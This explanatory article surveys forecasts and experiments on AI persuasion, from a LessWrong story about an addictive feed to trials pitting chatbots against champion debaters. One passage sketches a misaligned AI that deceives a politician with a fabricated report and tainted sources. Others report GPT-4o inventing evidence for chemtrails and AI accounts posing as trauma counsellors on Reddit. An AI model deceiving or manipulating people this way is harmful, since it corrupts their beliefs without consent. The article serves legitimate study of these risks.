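# Could AI persuasion suddenly make the internet hard to resist, and how would anyone recognise the threshold?

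## What exactly is being predicted, and by whom?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. It is closely related to the feed algorithm, which picks what a social media user sees next. Companies usually tune feed algorithms for predicted engagement, meaning the time, clicks and return visits that content gets. Generative models can now also make the content, including text, pictures, video and conversation. Some writers predict that this combination will soon produce content so compelling that many people cannot stop consuming it or cannot help being swayed by it. They expect the change to be abrupt.

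The most literal version of this prediction is "GTFO of the Social Internet Before you Can't", a 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often write about the risks of AI. ("GTFO" is rude slang for leaving at once.) Most of the post is a short story, followed by some discussion. The author had spent a few days trying to set out the reasoning in an essay, found it too hard, and wrote fiction to convey the mood instead. An earlier short post by the same author had stated only the thesis, and the story responds to a reader who had asked what would happen to people who did not get out in time.

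### The story of Miro

Miro has a job and likes old video games. His colleague Yindi sends him a link to a clip of a racing-game shortcut on NetMe, an invented platform. He tries the shortcut on his old television and gets it on the eighth attempt. By spring he spends four hours a day on NetMe, though he would be embarrassed to call it an interest. At this stage he still closes the app when the feed shows him a run of uninteresting videos.

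Then OpenBrain, an invented AI company, builds a system for NetMe that uses usage statistics and feedback to rewrite the feed algorithms many times an hour, keeping the changes that work. Users notice only the surveys about whether they enjoyed a video. Average use climbs to about eight and a half hours a day. Social scientists publish a paper on the rise, but it is already out of date. Miro still sends clips to his friends, but the algorithm now suggests which clip to send to whom, and his friends like its choices better than his. NetMe later adds a chat feature with AI personas drawn from the videos, and Miro names his favourite Yindee. The real Yindi, who has lost her job, meets him for a drink and plans to ask if she can stay at his place for a few days. He bounces his leg and checks the time, a phone buzzes on the table, and the evening ends.

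In the last part, the algorithms have learned that users with a perfect feed neglect themselves to death and never return, so the feed shows videos that are just interesting enough. Now and then Miro gets a motivational clip telling him to delete NetMe. The videos after it are always excellent, so he is rewarded each time he considers leaving and stays, and he never closes the app.

The story is useful because it is unusually specific about the mechanism, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen. A system at NetMe adjusts the feed, measures what people do, keeps the changes that raise the numbers, and repeats this faster than anyone outside can study it. Nobody at the company sets out to trap Miro. Miro does not enjoy himself, which the author stresses because older stories about irresistible technology tend to involve wireheading, the direct stimulation of pleasure, which makes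 their victims feel good.

The author thinks that events like these could happen by 2027, within two years of the post, and without artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person). The system in the story would not need artistic taste, because it could try many mediocre items on users and keep whichever ones held their attention. The author supports these claims mostly with personal observation. He or she watched a close acquaintance scroll through videos that might entertain a baby, and saw a friend's interests shift from video games and film to wrestling and Australian football within a year, though new drinking companions could explain that shift just as well.

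In the author's view, some people may already have succumbed to AI persuasion, and others will later, many at the same time. The author therefore advises leaving the internet early, means this literally, and has begun downloading whole YouTube channels to use offline.

The author has since updated the post as events seemed to bear it out. The main update concerns Sora, a social media app for short AI-generated videos that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 30 September 2025. O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, described the app as an attempt to attract people who were watching TikTok, YouTube and Meta's services. The launch confirmed one part of the forecast, that a leading AI company would build a feed of generated video. It did not show that anyone was unable to leave, and OpenAI later closed the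 app. Readers of the post disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved for closing it, and one suspected that the company simply wanted the computer chips for its language models. In September 2026 the author added that AI models that are better at mathematics might improve the feed algorithms themselves, and judged that such models now exist.

### Three claims in one prediction

The forecast is that content will become hard to stop consuming and hard to disbelieve, and that the change will be abrupt. Each of these three claims could be true without the others, and the evidence for them comes from different kinds of research.

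Content that is hard to stop consuming is a worry when it is compelling, meaning that people keep consuming or obeying it even when they would prefer not to. This shows up in data as a self-control gap, the difference between how much people use a service and how much they say they want to use it. High engagement alone does not show that content is compelling, since someone may watch videos for four hours and be glad of it. One reader of the LessWrong post gave a small example. The reader clicked one of the story's YouTube links by reflex, and a browser plugin installed to cut down on YouTube blocked the page.

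Content that is hard to disbelieve involves persuasion, which means changing what a person believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Researchers usually measure this as a persuasive effect, the average difference in attitude or behaviour between people who received a message and a control group who did not. A message can persuade people without holding their attention for long. For example, a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot could change someone's vote even if they never used it again.

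Miro's story contains surprisingly little persuasion of this sort. He thinks AI is bad when he spends four hours a day on NetMe, and he still thinks OpenBrain is evil when he spends more than twice that. The feed captures his evenings and leaves his stated opinions about AI roughly where they were. (It does change what he wants, so the separation is not perfect.)

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario that depends on belief instead. A busy politician has an AI system that has given surprisingly good advice up to now but, for its own reasons, is trying to convince the politician that a longtime advisor is disloyal. It makes the accusation directly, and other signs seem to support it. The chief of staff mentions that the advisor has been absent, a think tank report shows that his past recommendations were poor, and constituents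 write in to complain. The AI system fabricated the report. No single argument has to be brilliant, because the AI system has also influenced the sources that would normally expose the lie. Willpower would help Miro, but an intelligent person with strong willpower could fall for this lie as easily as anyone.

There is also a commercial reason to expect AI's abilities to hold attention and to change minds to develop at different speeds. A company can count every user's minutes and clicks automatically, but it needs a survey to find out whether someone's beliefs have changed and another to find out whether the change lasted. Advertising pays for engagement, whereas a campaign to change minds needs a sponsor, and the public tends to object when it finds one. If AI systems improve fastest where feedback is plentiful and easy to collect, they should get better at holding people's attention sooner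 than they get better at convincing them.

Finally, abrupt change means change that happens faster than people and institutions can notice it and respond. A technology could improve at a steady pace for years and still count as abrupt if regulators, researchers and users were slower, as the outdated paper in Miro's story illustrates. Miro would be just as stuck without abrupt change if his viewing hours had risen gradually over two decades, although the rest of society would have had time to see it coming.

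Superpersuasion is persuasion clearly stronger than the best humans achieve. Some writers mean a system that beats a skilled campaigner by a fair margin, while others mean one that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Evidence for the weaker version does not establish the stronger one. The threshold is the point at which a large share of people can no longer reliably resist or leave AI-driven online content. It describes a population, so a handful of people in Miro's condition would not show that society had crossed it. There is no agreed number for "a large share", which makes the forecast hard to refute.

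### Earlier forecasts

"Prepare to Leave The Internet", a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer niplav, raised the worry about attention before the story did. It argued that the optimization power of attention-grabbing systems, meaning roughly how effectively they search for whatever holds a user, is growing faster than any normal person's ability to defend against them. niplav expected this to continue, and concluded that people who value their time should limit their internet access more than they usually do. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump, because a steadily widening gap would be enough. But it does depend on defences improving slowly, and people can also defend themselves with software, as the reader with the plugin did.

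The journalist Charles Arthur similarly warned of a tsunami of addictive AI-created content. In *Lessin's five steps and the coming AI apocalypse*, Belshaw relays his central idea that unlimited generated content lets a company show people whatever keeps them watching, including just enough annoyance to re-engage them when their attention flags. Miro's feed has a similar rhythm in the final part of the story.

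Other writers worried mainly about belief. Wei Dai, who often writes about AI risk, imagined a system that takes any conclusion and any audience and returns the most convincing arguments available. People could then not join a discussion, online or off, without risking that somebody would hijack their values. The blogger Benquo replied that most people may already live in that world. If taking arguments at face value is a weakness, sensible people will ignore clever arguments and judge whether the speaker seems to be a friend by signs of group membership that are hard to fake. On this view, the public has a defence against superpersuasion that intellectuals lack, though it also keeps out true arguments.

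Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took up that exchange in 2020 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*. He described six kinds of tool:

- analyzers, which test and target messages as political campaigns already do
- feeders, which control what news and search results people see
- chatbots, which firms could first tune to engagement and then retrain to persuade
- coaches, which tell a human persuader what to say next
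- drugs that make people more suggestible
- the "Imperius Curse", an input that makes its target obey, which he presumed would work on AI systems and not on humans

Most of these already existed in weak form, and Kokotajlo saw no reason they could not improve a great deal before artificial general intelligence. His main argument was about data. Many persuasive strategies work only after somebody has refined them for a particular kind of person, and no human persuader has the time or the records to do that. A system with access to millions of conversations with similar people would have both. It would also learn continually, whereas past propagandists had to rely on slow and noisy signals.

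Kokotajlo expected progress to be slow and gradual, with defences improving too, and society's shared ability to work out what is true getting worse, but not massively. He did not rule out more extreme scenarios, and he sketched one way change could come quickly, which he called an overhang. In that scenario, nobody has seriously developed powerful persuasion tools because doing so is unethical and risky. As the cost falls, someone eventually tries, succeeds quickly because the underlying technology has been ready for years, and draws in richer competitors. But he doubted that the tools would improve discontinuously, and he gave only 5% credence to the idea that the problem might matter more than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He still cared about the moderate case, because even a modest decline in a society's reasoning would make it somewhat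 worse at handling every other danger.

In 2021, Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, made the question more precise by defining success. Her demanding case is a strong form of superpersuasion because the target is warned. The person knows that they are about to talk to an AI avatar, that it can fake videos, and that it may be lying. They talk for as long as they like. The system counts as highly competent at persuasion if there is about an even chance that the person comes away trusting the avatar above other sources of information for at least the next few days.

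In her two milder cases, the AI gains influence through longer acquaintance. In one, a person bonds with an AI companion (a chatbot used for friendship, romance or emotional support) over some months, and it comes to influence their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Whoever controls the companion chooses which opinions it promotes. In the other, an assistant proves so reliable on everyday matters that people let it filter their news and advise them on questions whose answers they cannot check.

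Barnes then estimated the chance that each of the three would become technically possible, given about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI systems could carry out long-range strategic plans. She gave 15% for the conversation in which the person is warned and 30% for each of the other two, and called the numbers very made-up. She estimated that AI systems capable of such planning would arrive in five to ten years, so the earliest date in her range was 2026.

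In the milder cases, engagement comes first and persuasion follows. Barnes thought persuasion was limited mainly by the time available for personal interaction. A spouse changes people's views more than a leaflet does, but nobody can give every voter that much personal contact. A product that people keep returning to would provide the time. The predictions about attention and belief are therefore separate, but the effects they describe could reinforce each other. Barnes also expected these technologies to take several years to spread and have their effect, which would make an abrupt change less likely.

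The best-known prediction, and the vaguest, came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote on social media in October 2023 that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, with its warning of "some very strange outcomes" and a count of 3.7 million views. News outlets picked it up within days (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Altman predicted the order of events, but did not say when they would happen, how far AI would surpass human persuaders, or whether the change would be sudden. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he explained why accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. That brings him closer to Miro's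 story, where the harm is also unplanned.

Suddenness is the least supported part of these forecasts. Kokotajlo thought it unlikely, Barnes expected slow diffusion, and niplav's and Altman's arguments do not depend on it. The idea that many people will succumb to AI persuasion at the same time comes mostly from the 2025 post.

### Captivity or chronic misery

The sharpest criticism of the post came from the reader who had asked what would happen to those left behind, and who found the answer an anticlimax. Miro spends his days irritated, watches videos and loses touch with some people, but he does not die, go mad or become anybody's servant. That is nobody's ideal, the reader wrote, but lives of quiet desperation have been common throughout history. Someone could have warned hunter-gatherers that farming would leave them standing around watching animals all day, or warned farmers that factory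 work would leave them stooped and maimed. Both warnings would have been correct, but both changes also brought large benefits. The social internet is like a city, with dangers that people must learn to avoid and with friends, work and news that they could not find elsewhere.

The author conceded much of this, including the benefits, and added another: the social internet had probably sped up the acceptance of gay people. But the author replied that a common misery is still worth preventing, and that a city's conveniences would not make up for leaving a person alone, in a job they disliked and neglecting their body. The author also said that the story deliberately stops early. It shows a likely outcome for people who can pay their own rent, and anything closer to total captivity would probably require the social media companies to win some larger contest for power.

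Another reader rejected the opening of the story altogether, saying that they routinely pass by plenty of interesting material online and that Miro was a zombie from the start. This is weak as a general answer, because people who comment on an essay about quitting social media are not a representative sample of the public. It does show that susceptibility varies, which the author already assumes in describing people as falling at different times.

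After the exchange, the prediction is more modest than its title suggests. Miro keeps his job for most of the story and feeds himself, and nothing physically prevents him from deleting the app. But he has lost the ability to act on a preference he sometimes still has. If enough people share his condition, that is past the threshold by the definition above, even though an outsider might see only a tired man looking at his phone.

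## How persuasive are AI systems today?

In text conversations, the best AI systems now shift people's stated opinions further than skilled human persuaders do. They shift opinions about five points more than champion debaters do on a 100-point scale, though most of the shift fades within months. This counts as superpersuasion in the weaker of its two senses, but no published experiment has shown anything close to the stronger one.

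### How a persuasion trial works

Researchers recruit a few hundred or a few thousand people, usually through a website that pays its members to take part in studies. Each participant rates how far they agree with a statement, such as that the UK should keep the monarchy, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment or control group. The treatment group talks to a persuader or reads a message, while the control group does something similar on an unrelated topic. Everyone then rates the statement again.

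The control group matters because people may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the conversation, such as thinking harder the second time or getting bored. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 65 in the treatment group and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 13 points, because agreement would have risen by two points anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so only the conversation or chance can explain the gap between them. Chance matters less as the number of participants grows.

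Careful researchers also preregister their trials, publishing their plan before collecting data so that they cannot pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. The best trials include a follow-up weeks or months later to see how much of the effect is left, though follow-ups cost money and some participants never reply.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI systems with human experts. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems for dangers. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. Three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy questions, and the fourth measured donations to charity. Participants typed to a partner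 without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. Conversations in the policy experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes.

The AI side included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers told the models to lead with information, since an earlier experiment with 76,977 people had found that to be the most effective approach. The models moved opinion by about 13 points relative to the control group, which chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. The human persuaders did less well:

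| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 people, from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

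The debaters, four of whom were world champions, voted on which policy questions the experiment would use and did about eight hours of paid research. They competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did against the AI. They were still less persuasive than the AI. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, the highest was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI.

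In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. After coaching, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims. The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second. But the debaters themselves improved by about one point, which could easily be chance.

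Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed worked much better, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words almost instantly, while a debater typically took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore attribute most of the AI's advantage to the number of checkable claims it makes. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of these claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinion moved, and once they adjusted for it, being an AI made no clear difference. People who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but their ratings of how understood they felt fell only about half as much. On this account, the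 AI persuades by getting through more material in fourteen minutes than a debater can type, not by finding a hidden weakness in each person.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. The limits changed both the length and the speed of the messages, and conversations full of checkable claims probably differ from others in other ways too. Checkable claims can also be false. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

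The set-up also disadvantaged the humans somewhat. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a professional working online certainly would. Canvassers, whose job is to talk to people, had to type instead. The experiments show that AI is more persuasive than people in rapid text chats between strangers, but not whether the same is true in face-to-face canvassing or between friends.

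#### Donations

For the fourth experiment, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then chose how much of a £1 bonus for taking part to give to the charity. In the June version of the paper, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.4 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 17.2 pence.

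In this experiment, AI outperformed professional fundraisers by 10.8 pence. That difference is more reliable than the headline claim that AI was nearly three times as effective, because the fundraisers' own effect was small and barely distinguishable from zero, which makes the ratio uncertain. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more on average.

#### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after the conversation for the first two experiments and about five months for the third. In the revised paper, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much of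 it they gave away. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but selective reporting is an unlikely explanation because the result makes their headline finding less impressive.

### A meta-analysis that found no difference

Six months earlier, the evidence had appeared to point the other way. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled all the studies its search found that directly compared AI and human persuaders and met strict conditions. There were seven, with 17,422 participants and twelve separate estimates. The paper measured the difference between AI and human persuaders using Hedges' *g*, which divides that difference by the usual spread of people's answers so that researchers can combine results from different scales. The pooled value was 0.02, with a plausible range from about −0.05 to 0.09. By convention,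 a *g* of 0.2 is small, so this is no difference for practical purposes.

Both findings can be right, because they concern different things. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Seven estimates came from a single written message, which in five cases was shorter than 200 words. In a short message, the AI can't present many facts or answer an objection. Hackenburg and colleagues also found a tie between AI and humans when they made their AI write at human length and speed.

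The estimates behind the average of 0.02 also varied a lot. Chance accounts for only about a quarter of that variation, so AI probably did better than humans in some of these settings and worse in others.

The meta-analysis has too little data to show which settings those were. When Hölbling and colleagues tested format, topic and model separately, none made a significant difference. When they analysed all three together, conversations appeared much more persuasive than single messages, and persuasion appeared easier on health than on politics. But the combined analysis estimated five comparisons from only twelve data points, and it also found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise.

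Other evidence suggests that conversation alone does not make AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared a generic AI message with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive ones, and found that neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. Conversation may help mainly when the AI uses it to supply more information.

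Older models seem to have been weaker in conversation, though. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o by voice on more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a conversation with the AI had 65% of the effect of a conversation with a human. A week later the AI's effect was 0.8%, or close to nothing. The test used speech and different questions, so comparing it with later results doesn't give a rate of progress. But GPT-4o was less persuasive than ordinary people, and within two years an AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, at least in text.

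### Conversations about elections

Party politics is a harder test because people tend to have firm views about candidates and have already heard most of the arguments. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. People were randomly assigned to talk to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

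In the American trial, about 2,300 people chatted with a bot for roughly six minutes. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Donald Trump supporters who talked to a bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, put the larger shift at roughly four times the effect of a traditional political advertisement.

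In Canada and Poland the shift was around ten points. David Rand, a senior author, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one respondent in ten there changed how they said they would vote. The smaller effect in America makes sense, because by 2024 most Americans had spent most of a decade forming a view of Trump, and the chat lasted only six minutes.

The participants knew they were talking to an AI and that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Beth Barnes set a similar condition in her hardest test, but she also required the person to end up trusting the AI itself. In this study, the average participant came to view a politician only slightly more favourably.

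Much of the effect then wore off. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that participants' views were still measurably different a month later, though less so. The journal's *Peer Review File* gives a figure from an earlier draft that covered only the United States, where around a third of the initial effect remained after more than a month. For a Trump supporter who had moved four points, that would leave a little over one point.

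The referees raised further doubts. One pointed out that people willing to chat with a bot for several minutes may be unusually open to it, and that real voters are busier and more cynical. Another noted that a committed supporter can easily move from 100 to 98 on a scale, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The one in ten who switched in Canada and Poland partly answer that question, but they switched on a survey, and nobody checked how they voted.

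If a campaign could hold such a conversation with every voter the day before polling, a shift of even one or two points could decide a close election, though the main difficulty would be getting voters to take part.

### Conspiracy theories

The most durable effect so far came from trying to make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory using facts specific to it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still down by about as much two months later.

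Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI could do the reverse. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. This time the participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for it or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference between the two effects was well within chance, so the AI was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

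Before talking to GPT-4o, one participant was 49% confident that the government controls behaviour with chemtrails, chemicals that some people believe aircraft secretly spray. (The visible trails are ordinary condensation.) After GPT-4o presented invented evidence, the participant was 99% confident. A second conversation corrected the falsehoods, and confidence fell to 10%.

Beliefs shifted by 40 points or more in only 16% of participants who heard the case against their theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. These shares matter more than the averages for identifying a threshold, because an average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people were completely won over. Large shifts toward a false belief were uncommon even though participants had picked a subject on which they were undecided.

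The standard version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them held up at 11.0 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory. These measures protect people from a careless company, but they don't stop someone who wants to deceive people from running their own model.

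Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because Costello and colleagues corrected them within minutes. The correction left people less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start, so the new beliefs were easy to reverse soon after they formed. The study did not test what happens to someone who hears no correction and spends the next month talking to the same AI about the same theory.

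### The Reddit experiment

All these trials happen inside surveys, which is an obvious objection to them. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this problem by testing AI on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters who change their minds, even partly, award a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them.

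The researchers compared three kinds of AI comment. For the first, the model saw only the post it was answering. For the second, it also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had made from the poster's Reddit history. For the third, the researchers trained the model on past comments that had won deltas. In a draft paper, they reported success rates of about 17% for the first kind, 18% for the second and 9% for the third, compared with about 3% for ordinary human comments. They concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as the humans on the forum.

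Those numbers deserve little weight. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI comment, but they had no comparable group of motivated human persuaders. The 3% figure covers everyone who commented, including people who arrived late or only wanted to make a small point. A delta is also a public courtesy, awarded on the spot, and doesn't measure how far an opinion moved or whether the change lasted.

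The AI also wrote under false identities, including a trauma counsellor, a rape survivor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. If one of these comments changed a poster's mind, nobody can tell how much was due to the argument and how much to the invented identity. The comparison among the AI comments is more trustworthy, and it showed that personal information made almost no difference, which fits what Argyle and colleagues found about tailored messages.

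The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and people were furious because nobody on the forum had consented. The researchers decided not to publish, so the draft never went through peer review. Their experiment still showed that AI comments could appear in a busy forum for months without its members noticing, which is worrying regardless of how persuasive the comments were.

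### What the trials leave out

Except in the Reddit experiment, researchers paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, and the participants agreed to hold a conversation before they knew what it was about. Outside a study, anyone who finds a chatbot tedious can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that conversations this long are hard to reproduce without paying people. Their results therefore measure how far AI can move people whose attention it already has, but not whether it can get their attention.

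Studies usually measured opinions minutes after the conversation ended. Some of the measured change may be politeness towards a partner who had made an effort, and comparison with a control group that talked about something else cannot rule this out. When researchers checked again later, how much of the effect remained depended on the subject. Reductions in belief in conspiracy theories lasted for two months, about a third of the effect on American voters lasted a month, and only about a seventh of the effect on British policy opinions remained after five to ten months. A change in a specific factual belief may last longer because the person has seen the evidence against that belief, whereas people hear new arguments about pensions or immigration every week.

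The largest gap in the evidence is about behaviour. The donations involved at most £1 of money that participants had only just received. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), several of the same researchers found that a conversation with an AI made people considerably more likely to sign a petition. But across fifteen combinations of AI model and type of conversation, those that raised support for the petition most were not the ones that won the most signatures. A change of opinion is therefore not a reliable guide to what a person will do. None of these trials checked how anyone voted.

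The trials also told the AI to persuade, which most users never do. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations, many of them with models that had no such instruction. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of comments by people on Reddit. Their list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, so almost any helpful answer would qualify. The study shows that chatbots routinely use these techniques in ordinary conversations, but no people took part in the simulations, so it could not measure whether the techniques change minds.

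Some gaps in this evidence could make AI look less persuasive than it is. In most of these trials, a person had one short conversation on a subject with a stranger. None tested the slower influence of an AI companion that Barnes described. A trial of that influence would have to run for months and follow people who kept returning to the companion by choice.

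## Is the ability of the models what limits AI persuasion?

The ability of the models limits how compelling AI-made content can be. Someone who finds AI videos dull or AI arguments predictable is noticing the limits of today's models. It seems to follow that AI persuasion cannot improve suddenly unless the models do, and that anyone watching their general progress would see the change coming. This is a reason to doubt that the change will be abrupt.

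If people are safe because the models are weak, they become less safe each time the models improve. Someone who closes an app because its videos are poor has not learned to resist good ones. The argument assumes that companies already use all the persuasive ability their models have, which may not be true.

The experiments only partly support the idea that ability limits AI persuasion. Models that can't write a coherent paragraph persuade nobody. But among models that write well, size affects persuasiveness less than how a company trains the model and what someone tells it to do.

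### One message from each of 24 models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested whether bigger models write more persuasive messages. They compared 24 models, measuring size by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The smallest had 70 million. The makers of the largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, have not published their sizes, but the researchers estimated them at 300 billion or more. Each model wrote arguments of about 200 words for ten American policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college. The researchers then showed each of 25,982 Americans one message or none and asked for their opinions.

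A message from a model of average size in the sample, about 38 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Bigger models did better, but the gains followed a logarithmic curve, with each tenfold increase in size adding about 2.9 points. Going from 70 billion parameters to 700 billion therefore adds as much as going from 7 billion to 70 billion, although it takes ten times as many new parameters. An extra billion parameters adds about 0.18 points to a model with 7 billion and about 0.002 points to one with 700 billion.

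Even this curve may overstate how persuasive the largest models are. It implies that a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by nearly five points, yet neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a small open model. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, gave a lower figure for future growth in its account of the version of the study published in March 2025. It said the best-fitting curve implies that going from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion might add less than one point. The two figures for future growth don't match, but both are small for such an expensive change.

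The researchers also looked for the reason bigger models did better. They found that persuasion was reliably predicted by a basic score out of three, with one point each for writing legibly, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Length, vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language did not reliably predict it. Models that averaged two or less on the basic score persuaded nobody. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the advantage of size shrank towards zero. The largest models already scored three out of three, so they had no room to improve on it.

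Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the persuasiveness of short written messages may soon hit a ceiling. They were cautious about coherence as the explanation, because researchers can't randomly assign a model's coherence, and something else that comes with size could be responsible. They also hadn't trained any model to be persuasive, and a 200-word message leaves little room for skills such as answering an objection.

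### Scale, training, instructions and personal data

A conversation gives a better model more chances to outperform a weaker one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. This time the researchers measured scale by the computing power used in a model's initial training, which varied by a factor of more than 10,000.

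Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points. At that rate, a model that moves people by 10 points today would move them by 11.6 with ten times the computing power, 13.2 with a hundred times, and 14.8 with a thousand times. Reaching 20 points would take about two million times the computing power. The trend is not reliable that far out, but it shows how little persuasion a developer can gain from scale alone.

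Diminishing returns to scale are compatible with steady progress over time. If developers multiplied computing power by ten every two years, persuasion would rise along the same curve by 1.6 points every two years for as long as they could pay for it. A sudden jump is much harder to reconcile with diminishing returns, unless somebody suddenly makes a far larger model than any before it.

Scale was also only one of the things the researchers varied. They compared it with post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable chatbot, as well as with instructions and with personal information about the participant:

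| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 times the computing power | 1.6 |
| 100 times the computing power | 3.2 |
| Newer post-training by OpenAI (GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, with open Llama models | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, with companies' finished models | 0.6 |
| Copying the most persuasive earlier conversations, with open Llama models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
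| An instruction to lead with facts and evidence, against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The most telling comparison is between the two versions of GPT-4o. They were probably the same size, and OpenAI wasn't running an experiment on persuasion. The newer version improved on the older one's persuasiveness by more than the curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which outside estimates suggest are considerably larger. Across the companies' finished models, the researchers found no reliable link between scale and persuasion. Scale may still help these models, but each company post-trains in its own undisclosed way, and those differences could hide the effect.

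Models could therefore suddenly become much more persuasive through a routine update, without getting larger. Someone tracking only the size of new models would have missed the largest improvement in the study.

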